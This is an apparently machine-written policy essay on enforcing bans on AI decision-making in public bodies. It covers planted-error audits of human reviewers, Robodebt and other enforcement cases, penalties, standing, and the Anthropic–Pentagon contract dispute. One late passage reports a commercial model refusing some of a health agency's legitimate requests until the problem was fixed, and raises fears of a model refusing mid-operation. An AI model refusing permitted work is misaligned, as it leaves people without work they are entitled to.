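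If the AI's advice is hidden until an officer enters her own answer, she has to decide every case from scratch, so the AI saves her little time. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) cites research in which this method reduced over-reliance on AI, but people trusted and liked it less than designs that showed the advice at once. Some officers would enter any answer just to see the recommendation. An office could save time by hiding the advice in a random 5% of cases, but officers would know which cases those were and might take more care over them. Hiding the advice therefore works better as a routine for serious decisions, such as removing a child from a home, than as a way to catch rubber-stamping.

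An office can also test whether the advice improves decisions by withholding it completely in some cases. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) uses a randomised trial of this kind at real bail hearings to compare judges' decisions with and without a risk score. The trial had no group of cases decided by the score alone, which makes it much harder to tell whether the judges improved on the score.

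### Planted errors

In a planted-error test, the auditor gives officers recommendations that she knows to be wrong and counts how many they approve. Airports test X-ray screeners in a similar way, by adding images of weapons to scans of ordinary bags. In a benefits office, the auditor could take a closed claim whose correct result nobody disputes, change the name and dates, attach a wrong recommendation and put it in an officer's queue. The case system must block any resulting letter or payment so that no real claimant suffers.

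Ten planted errors will expose most bad reviewers. An officer who approves 30% of wrong recommendations has about a 97% chance of missing at least one of the ten (1 − 0.7¹⁰). But a careful officer who approves only 5% still has about a 40% chance of missing at least one (1 − 0.95¹⁰). If the office disciplined everyone who missed one of the ten, it would punish many of its better staff.

A longer test can distinguish the two officers. If an officer catches all 60 planted errors, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that her miss rate is below about 5%, because an officer who missed 5% would get a perfect score about once in 20 attempts (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046). But a perfect score is a strict standard. Allowing up to eight misses would pass nearly all careful officers and almost none of those who miss 30%.

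| Officer's true miss rate | Chance of missing at least one of 10 | Chance of catching all 60 | Chance of missing eight or fewer of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 55% | Nearly 100% |
| 5% | 40% | 5% | 99.7% |
| 30% | 97% | Nearly 0% | 0.2% |

These figures assume that all planted errors are equally hard to spot. An auditor who plants only absurd ones, such as a claimant born in 1890, will make human review look more effective than it is. She should copy mistakes the system really makes. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) describes a hypothetical mistake involving Avola, a Dutch decision-support tool whose public register entry says that caseworkers have the final say. A check against government records fails, the citizen's data is out of date, and the caseworker doesn't notice because she believes the software simply applies the law. An auditor could plant a claim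 with an old address or last year's income and see who queries it.

The auditor also needs to know the right answer, which is not always possible. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that human overseers under the EU's law must protect fundamental rights as well as catch inaccurate outputs, and whether a decision discriminates often depends on context and legal judgment. That makes it hard to prove that the machine misled the reviewer. Planted errors suit questions of fact, such as whether a medical certificate has expired. They are much less useful for testing judgments, such as whether a claimant's hardship justifies waiving a debt, unless the planted recommendation is so harsh that no reasonable official would accept it.

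#### Officers who learn to spot the tests

Officers will look for signs that a case is a test, such as a claimant who has no earlier letters on file and never phones the office, and they will tell each other what they notice. The auditor can make tests harder to recognise by building them from real closed files and changing the type of error each month. She should also plant some unusual cases with correct recommendations, because otherwise an officer could pass by rejecting anything that looks strange.

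The best check is to compare how often officers catch planted errors with how often they catch real ones. If officers catch 95% of planted errors, but a second look at a random sample of their ordinary cases shows that they approved half of the wrong recommendations, they have probably learned to recognise the tests, or the planted errors are too easy to spot.

An officer in late 2026 could also catch every planted error without reading anything, by pasting each file into another AI model and asking it to find mistakes. But models often make the same mistakes. In Yorke's experiment with questions to prime ministers, for 191 of about 1,200 questions, eight set-ups of the same model all chose the same topic and the human coders chose a different one. A second model might therefore catch the auditor's planted errors but miss the ones that the office's own system makes.

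### What real review costs

An office that handles 500,000 claims a year and spends 15 minutes reviewing each needs 125,000 hours of work, or about 78 full-time officers. One person could approve them all at ten seconds each. Testing adds little work, since 60 planted claims would take each officer about 15 hours a year, roughly 1% of their working time. But if officers fail the test because they have too many cases, the office will have to hire more of them or reduce the number of decisions that need review. If only refusals needed a human decision, and the office refused one claim in five, it would need about 16 officers.

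Some offices try to save money by sending people only the cases in which the AI has low confidence. How much they save can depend on technical choices made without review in mind. When Yorke applied the same confidence threshold to all eight set-ups, the share of answers flagged for human review ranged from 0.9% to 41.0%. The 37 British and EU policy documents that Yorke analysed call for testing and oversight but leave many such choices to suppliers and public bodies. An auditor should therefore also check a sample of the cases that no person saw.

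### When the AI is more accurate than the reviewer

A reviewer can catch most of the AI's errors and still make the results worse. Suppose the AI recommends the right decision on 9,900 of 10,000 claims and the wrong one on 100. An officer corrects 70 of the wrong recommendations, but she also overrules 2% of the right ones, which adds 198 new errors. With the 30 she missed, the office ends up with 228 errors instead of 100. To reduce the total, she would have to overrule fewer than about 0.7% of the right recommendations. Auditors therefore need to check whether officers' overrides were right, because counting only missed errors would not reveal this problem.

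Some evidence suggests that people overrule good advice too often. *Putting a Human in the Loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2022) found in an online experiment that keeping a human involved made people more willing to use an algorithm but made the decisions less accurate. The Los Angeles caseworkers answered only about 76% of questions correctly, even with suggestions that were right at least 96% of the time, so they must also have rejected or overlooked correct suggestions on at least a fifth of the questions.

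Whether the AI is more accurate than staff will differ from office to office. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (2026) cites a finding that 44% of refusals of food stamps in the US are incorrect. But the best model on Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* leaderboard answers only about 77% of questions about the same programme correctly. The two figures measure different things, so neither shows whether a particular office should trust its software or its staff.

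People may also disagree about what counts as an error. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war-crimes appeal that earlier researchers had given to 31 US federal judges. The judges were influenced by how sympathetic the defendant seemed, while the model ignored this and followed precedent. The model did better by the legal standard, under which sympathy was irrelevant. Someone who wants judges to show mercy might still prefer the judges' answers, and a planted-error test could not resolve that disagreement.

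If tests show that reviewers make the results worse, a legislature may still want a person to answer for each decision. It could limit the damage by letting officers overturn refusals but not approvals. Their mistakes would then cost the treasury money, but no eligible claimant would be worse off than if the AI had decided alone. The legislature could also require officers to get a colleague's agreement before overruling a recommendation, although this would discourage good overrides as well as bad ones.

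Green would require an agency to publish evidence that its proposed human oversight works, and then win public approval, before using an algorithm in important decisions. Before the system decides anyone's claim, the agency could get much of that evidence by testing whether the officers who will do the job catch planted errors at the speed they will have to work.

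## Penalties, and who can enforce them

If an auditor plants errors in a benefits office's queue and its officers approve nearly all of them, she has good evidence that software is deciding claims in breach of a ban. But in most countries she cannot order the office to stop, and the people who can are part of the same state as the office. The minister may have bought the software to meet a savings target, government lawyers will defend its use in court, and taxpayers will pay any fine.

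Public bodies often come close to choosing their own inspectors, which private firms don't usually do. Yorke found that British policy documents emphasise public bodies checking their own use of AI, while EU documents place substantial testing duties on suppliers. Both agencies and suppliers have reasons not to find a breach, because the agency relies on the software and the supplier sells it.

### Who can act against a public body

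| Enforcer | Powers | Independence | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courts | Annul decisions, order an agency to stop using a system, award compensation | High, but judges must wait for someone to sue | In 2020 a court in The Hague struck down the rules behind SyRI, which combined Dutch residents' data to flag likely fraud |
| Audit offices | Demand records, test systems, publish findings | High if they answer to the legislature | In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine government algorithms, and six failed its basic requirements |
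| Data-protection authorities | Order a body to stop processing personal data, and in many countries fine it | Fairly high in the EU, where the law guarantees it | In 2021 the Dutch authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million, partly for using nationality to score childcare benefit claims |
| Legislatures | Question ministers, cut funding, change the law | Low when the government controls a majority | A Dutch parliamentary inquiry into the same childcare benefits led the cabinet to resign in January 2021 |
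| Inspectors general | Search an agency's records from the inside | Depends on who can dismiss them | In 2019 the Los Angeles police inspector general criticised LASER, a programme that picked people and places to watch, and the police ended it |
| Affected people | Appeal and sue | Complete, but they rarely know how the office decided | In 2019 Deanna Amato won a case against Australia's Robodebt scheme |
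| Whistleblowers | Reveal what the official records leave out | Low, because the agency controls their careers | In 2017 Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, warned the head of her department about false Robodebt debts |

The enforcers best at finding a breach mostly cannot end it. An audit office can test an agency's model and publish the results, but the agency may ignore them. A judge can order the agency to comply, but only if somebody brings a case. A legislature could fix this by letting the audit office take agencies to court.

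Data-protection authorities can investigate and punish, although the GDPR lets each EU country decide whether its authority may fine public bodies. They deal only with personal data, so they could act against a model that scores benefit claimants, but probably not against SKAI's vote on a bond issue.

Inspectors general can lose their independence quickly. President Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025. That September, a federal judge ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate anyone.

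Taylor took her warning to the head of the department that ran the scheme, who had little reason to welcome it. The Australian government gave up the method she had criticised almost three years later. A whistleblower law should let staff go straight to an outside auditor. It should also cover contractors' employees, since they may be the only people who know how a model works. The Point's *Robodebt findings spark calls to fix NACC and protect whistleblowers* (2026) shows that Australians were still debating whistleblower protection nine years after Taylor's warning.

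### Why Robodebt took so long to stop

Robodebt's income averaging was simple enough for any welfare lawyer to check, and government lawyers had advised in 2014 that it might not be lawful. The scheme still went ahead. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* gives part of the reason. The commission found that one official, Mark Withnell, intentionally misled colleagues in another department in 2015 while they were preparing the proposal for cabinet. It also found that a second official, Serena Wilson, intentionally misled the office of the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, when it examined the scheme in 2017. The Ombudsman's office was independent and examined the scheme while it was still running, but it relied on the officials it was investigating for information.

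The scheme had been running in some form since 2015, and claimants were winning individual cases by 2017. But the tribunal that heard them did not publish its decisions, and the government did not appeal, so each win cancelled one person's debt but did not stop the scheme. When Madeleine Masterton sued in the Federal Court in early 2019, the government reduced her debt to zero, so the court had nothing to decide. Amato sued next. In November 2019 the government stopped relying on averaging alone, and the court declared Amato's debt invalid the same month.

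By then the government had taken A$721 million from around 400,000 people, or about A$1,800 each, according to SBS's *Robodebt referrals will not be pursued by federal corruption watchdog*. Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’* (2026) reports that one of them, Felicity de Somerville, lost A$11,500 from her bank account without warning in 2017. The government did not announce refunds until May 2020. In 2021 the Federal Court approved a settlement that SBS puts at A$1.8 billion, mostly refunds and cancelled debts. Only A$112 million was compensation, less than A$300 per person. In 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million. SBS also links the scheme to several suicides.

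The cost of annulling decisions grows much faster than the delay. Suppose software unlawfully stops 1,000 allowances a month, each worth €800 a month. If a court annuls all the decisions after three months, the office owes the first group three payments, the second group two and the third group one. That makes 6,000 payments, or €4.8 million. In general, after T months the office owes

1,000 × €800 × T(T + 1)/2

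After three years, this comes to about €533 million. That is 111 times the bill after three months, for a delay 12 times as long. Deciding the 36,000 claims again would cost far less, because at 15 minutes each it would take about six officers one year.

A bill of that size gives judges a reason to leave unlawful decisions in place. American courts weigh the seriousness of an agency's errors against the disruption that annulling its decision would cause. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) cites a case in which an appeals court declined to annul a decision partly because doing so might have led to blackouts. A government could make the same argument about half a billion euros in arrears, and its argument would be stronger if it had broken the law for longer.

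A legislature can make mass annulment easier to manage by dividing it into stages. The court could order the office to restart every allowance immediately, then give it six months to decide the old claims again and pay arrears to everyone who was entitled to them. The office should have to review all the cases without waiting for people to apply, as Michigan did with fraud findings that nobody had appealed. Some eligible people would wait longer for their arrears, but a judge would be more likely to grant the order.

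### What each penalty does

| Penalty | Who bears the cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Annulling decisions | The treasury | The bill grows with delay, so judges may hesitate |
| Stopping the system | The office, and claimants who wait longer | The office may no longer have the staff to do the work |
| Withholding money | The office, and the people it serves | A broad cut can hurt the claimants whom the ban protects |
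| Fining the body | Taxpayers | The money often goes from one public account to another |
| Disciplining or prosecuting an official | The official | Intent is hard to prove, and blame may fall on junior staff |

Stopping the system early is usually the best of these, because it prevents the arrears from building up, but it works only if people can take over. An office that has dismissed its case officers can truthfully tell the judge that switching off the software would leave every claimant unpaid. A ban should therefore require each office to keep a plan for working without the software and to rehearse it for a day or two each year.

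The Dutch fine of €2.75 million shows the problem with fining a public body. The tax administration paid it out of public money, and the state received it. The fine brought publicity and an official finding of discrimination, but it was tiny compared with the billions of euros that the government has since set aside for the affected parents. A better penalty would make the office pay a fixed sum, say €500, to each person whose claim was unlawfully decided by software. An office that stopped 1,000 allowances a month in this way would owe €500,000 for each month it continued, and claimants would have a reason to come forward.

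Withholding money works best when the legislature forbids spending on a particular system without cutting the rest of the office's budget. In the United States, federal officials who spend money that Congress has not authorised can be disciplined or criminally charged, though they are almost never prosecuted.

Australia tried to hold individuals responsible for Robodebt. A royal commission, a public inquiry with strong legal powers, referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission in July 2023. In June 2024, the anti-corruption commission announced that it would not investigate. *Report to the Inspector of National Anti-Corruption Commission* (Robertson, 2025) says this was essentially because an investigation would add nothing of value in the public interest. The Inspector who oversees the commission found that its head had stayed too involved in that decision, despite a professional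 connection with one of the six. The commission then started an investigation in April 2025, heard more than 40 witnesses, and published its findings in March 2026. It found serious corrupt conduct by Withnell and Wilson and cleared the other four, including the former prime minister Scott Morrison, who had been social services minister when the scheme began.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission did not refer either official to prosecutors, because it had too little admissible evidence to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt. A criminal court could not hear key admissions that the commission had obtained in its own investigation. Investigators who can compel witnesses to answer are more likely to learn what happened, but they often cannot use the answers to convict anyone. De Somerville called the outcome "grossly disappointing".

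Some others faced milder consequences. Information Age's *Commission finds serious corrupt conduct in robodebt rollout* reports that 16 people had been referred to the Australian Public Service Commission, which oversees the conduct of officials. The Public Service Commission found in 2024 that 12 of them had broken the code of conduct.

A ban could make individual responsibility easier to prove by requiring the head of each office to sign a yearly statement that people had decided the reserved cases, and to attach the results of planted-error tests. A head who signed a false statement with those results attached could not easily claim ignorance. Penalties should fall mainly on these heads. A clerk who approves a flag in ten seconds often has 120 to clear that day, and if she were prosecuted, her successor would face the same workload.

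### Who has the right to sue

Standing is the right to bring a case. In American federal courts, a claimant usually has to show that she has suffered a concrete injury, that the defendant caused it and that a court can remedy it. The warehouse worker whose allowance stopped can easily show this, so people harmed by a decision can sue under a decision rule, provided they learn that software was involved. A union can often sue under a duties rule because its members have lost work or pay.

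An office rule is harder to enforce, because an AI minister may harm the public without harming any particular person. The Albanian lawmakers who challenged Diella failed partly for lack of standing. A force rule is even harder to enforce. In 2010, a federal judge dismissed a lawsuit by the father of Anwar al-Awlaki, an American in Yemen whom the US government had reportedly approved for killing. The judge held that the father lacked standing to sue for his son, and that much of the dispute was for the political branches to resolve. A foreign family suing over a relative killed by an autonomous weapon would probably fail too.

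If nobody can invoke a ban in court, a government that ignores it risks only criticism. Ministers may still obey because they respect the law or fear the voters, but those who do are not the ones a ban has to restrain. The law should therefore name people who can sue without having suffered an injury themselves. There are several models:

- Organisations. Dutch civil-society groups brought the SyRI case on behalf of the public, so they did not have to find someone whom the system had wrongly flagged.
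- A minority of legislators. In France, 60 members of either chamber can bring a new law before the Constitutional Council.
- Any resident. Some American states let taxpayers sue to stop illegal public spending.

Political rivals could use such rights to harass agencies. Several American environmental laws deal with this problem by requiring citizens to give 60 days' notice before they sue, so that the offender can fix the breach first. A similar notice period would suit most breaches of a ban on AI decisions, but claimants who have lost their income should not have to wait.

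A government can also try to end a case by removing the claimant's standing. Masterton lost hers when the government cancelled her debt. To prevent this, a legislature could let judges finish a case after the agency has paid the claimant, if the same software is still deciding other people's claims. It could also let claimants sue as a group, which a federal court refused to allow in a case about Michigan's MiDAS system.

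### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Suppliers can also enforce limits by refusing to sell their AI, restricting its use by contract, or training the model to refuse certain tasks. In 2026 a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested how much protection a contract provides.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms of use prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of them but kept these two. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production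 Act to make it supply Claude without the limits.

Anthropic refused, and on February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced the designation, which lets the government exclude suppliers that might spy on it or sabotage its systems. He also barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic.

Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enables kinds of domestic surveillance that existing laws were not written to address. It accepted that the military makes military decisions, and Amodei, its chief executive, repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. According to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026), the company's lawyer told an appeals court that the government could stop buying the model if it did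 not trust it, and that Congress requires agencies to consider such milder measures first. The government's lawyer replied that the Pentagon had to act quickly.

The Pentagon argued that the law and elected leaders already limit what the military may do, and that no supplier should have a veto over lawful operations. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, made the same case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. He accepted that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but argued that an essential supplier creates uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses. The government also feared that Anthropic might alter Claude to fail or refuse requests during an operation.

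Supporters of a ban should take the objection to a private veto seriously, because nobody elected Anthropic and it could relax its limits as easily as it imposed them. The fear of sabotage was more contested. The government conceded that Anthropic had no access to Claude once the Pentagon had installed it, and later cited the risk that the company would tamper with a future update.

Hegseth had used two different laws, so the case went to two courts, which disagreed. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. She struck down one designation and blocked the government-wide ban and the order to contractors. On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority rejected the claim of retaliation and thought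 it reasonable to worry about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly", according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in Defense Department work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The court had not ruled on the request by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted that it would grant a rehearing (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

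Even a complete victory for Anthropic would not restore its two limits, because a customer can avoid one company's limits by switching to a company without them. Judge Lin stressed that the Pentagon may choose another supplier. Hegseth had already instructed officials in January to put "any lawful use" into every AI contract, and he told Anthropic that many other vendors had never raised its concerns.

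Anthropic would also have had difficulty detecting a breach, because it could not see directly how the Pentagon used Claude. Its limits were purely contractual, and it had no technical means of enforcing them. The people the limits protected could not have enforced them either, because someone under surveillance is not a party to the contract and usually cannot sue over it.

Enforcing such terms can also be very expensive for the supplier. Anthropic estimated that the government's measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, many times the value of the agreement. In its request for a rehearing, it argued that the appeals ruling puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

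If a model were trained to refuse prohibited requests, enforcement would not depend on anyone noticing a breach. But refusals can block legitimate work. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. An unexpected refusal during a battle could get people killed, which is roughly what the appeals court feared.

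The legislature should instead set the limits and require them in every contract. No supplier would then lose business by insisting on them, and the limits would have democratic authority. Suppliers could still help by keeping logs and reporting breaches to an auditor, if the law protected them from retaliation.

### How a ban can come undone

A government that dislikes a ban can sometimes remove it instead of breaking it. This is easiest before the ban takes effect, when no claimant has benefited from it and no agency has hired reviewers. New York removed its requirement for human review at that stage. Agencies need time to prepare, but a legislature can start with simple duties, such as telling people when software contributed to a decision, and phase in the rest.

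Waivers, like the one for the Pentagon's review of autonomous weapons, can weaken a ban without a vote. A waiver does less damage if it names the official who granted it, covers only one system, expires after a few months and is reported to the legislature immediately.

Some emergency exemptions are reasonable. If a flood brings a benefits office 50,000 claims in a week, few people would want families to go without money while officers read every file. The office could let software grant emergency payments but require a person to make any decision to refuse one. The exemption should also end automatically, though an expiry date is a weak limit if the exemption can be renewed. American presidents have renewed the national emergency over Iran every year since 1979.

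#### Federal pressure on American states

The federal government can also challenge a state's ban. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the attorney general to set up a task force to confront state AI laws that were "more than minimally burdensome", and the Commerce Department to list them, according to The News International's *States press ahead with AI laws despite Trump's warning* (2026). Some states could also lose federal broadband money under the order.

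Despite the pressure, states introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025. However, Levy (2026) reports in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging* that legislators have moved from sweeping bills, which governors often vetoed, to narrower ones.

An executive order cannot by itself cancel a state law, but Congress can. In June 2026, two House members, one from each party, released a draft bill that would override some state AI laws for three years (Kelley 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). It would cover laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. A state's ban on certain uses of AI by its own agencies would probably survive, because it doesn't target development.

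Bans on AI in state government are safer from federal interference than most AI laws. Trump's order called for federal legislation that would leave states free to regulate their own purchase and use of AI. Rules on who can hold state office have further protection, because in 1991 the Supreme Court treated a state's power to set qualifications for its senior officials as central to self-government, and held that Congress must be explicit if it wants to interfere. Federal money is the bigger risk, because states run many federally funded programmes and Congress could attach conditions that favour automation.

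#### Statutes and constitutional amendments

An ordinary statute lasts only as long as a majority wants it. Legislators who want a ban to outlast them can put it in the constitution, as Krell proposes for AI-made laws in California, or, in some states, ask voters to pass it as a statute.

| | Ordinary statute | Statute passed by California's voters | Amendment to California's constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
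| Who can repeal it | The legislature, usually by a simple majority and with the governor's signature | The voters, unless the measure lets the legislature change it | The voters |
| Can a later ordinary law create exceptions? | Yes | Only if the measure allows it | No, if they conflict with the amendment |
| Can federal law override it? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How easily can the state correct a mistake? | Easily | With difficulty | With difficulty |

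New York's legislature could not have repealed the human review requirement so quietly if it had been in the state constitution. An amendment would also let judges strike down later statutes that contradict it, including a hurried exemption in a budget bill. But an amendment would give no extra protection against Congress, because federal law overrides state constitutions as well as state statutes.

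Putting a definition of AI in a constitution is risky because it is hard to change. If New York had done this with its current definition, simple scripts and fixed rules would stay outside the job bans until voters approved a change. A definition that was too broad might forbid useful software for years. An amendment can also leave judges to decide what its key words mean, as Krell's would.

An office rule is well suited to a constitution because it needs no definition of AI. A right for residents to enforce the rule in court is also well suited to a constitution, since a government that wanted to ignore the rule would otherwise try to remove that right first. The lists of reserved decisions and covered software belong in a statute because they will need frequent revision.
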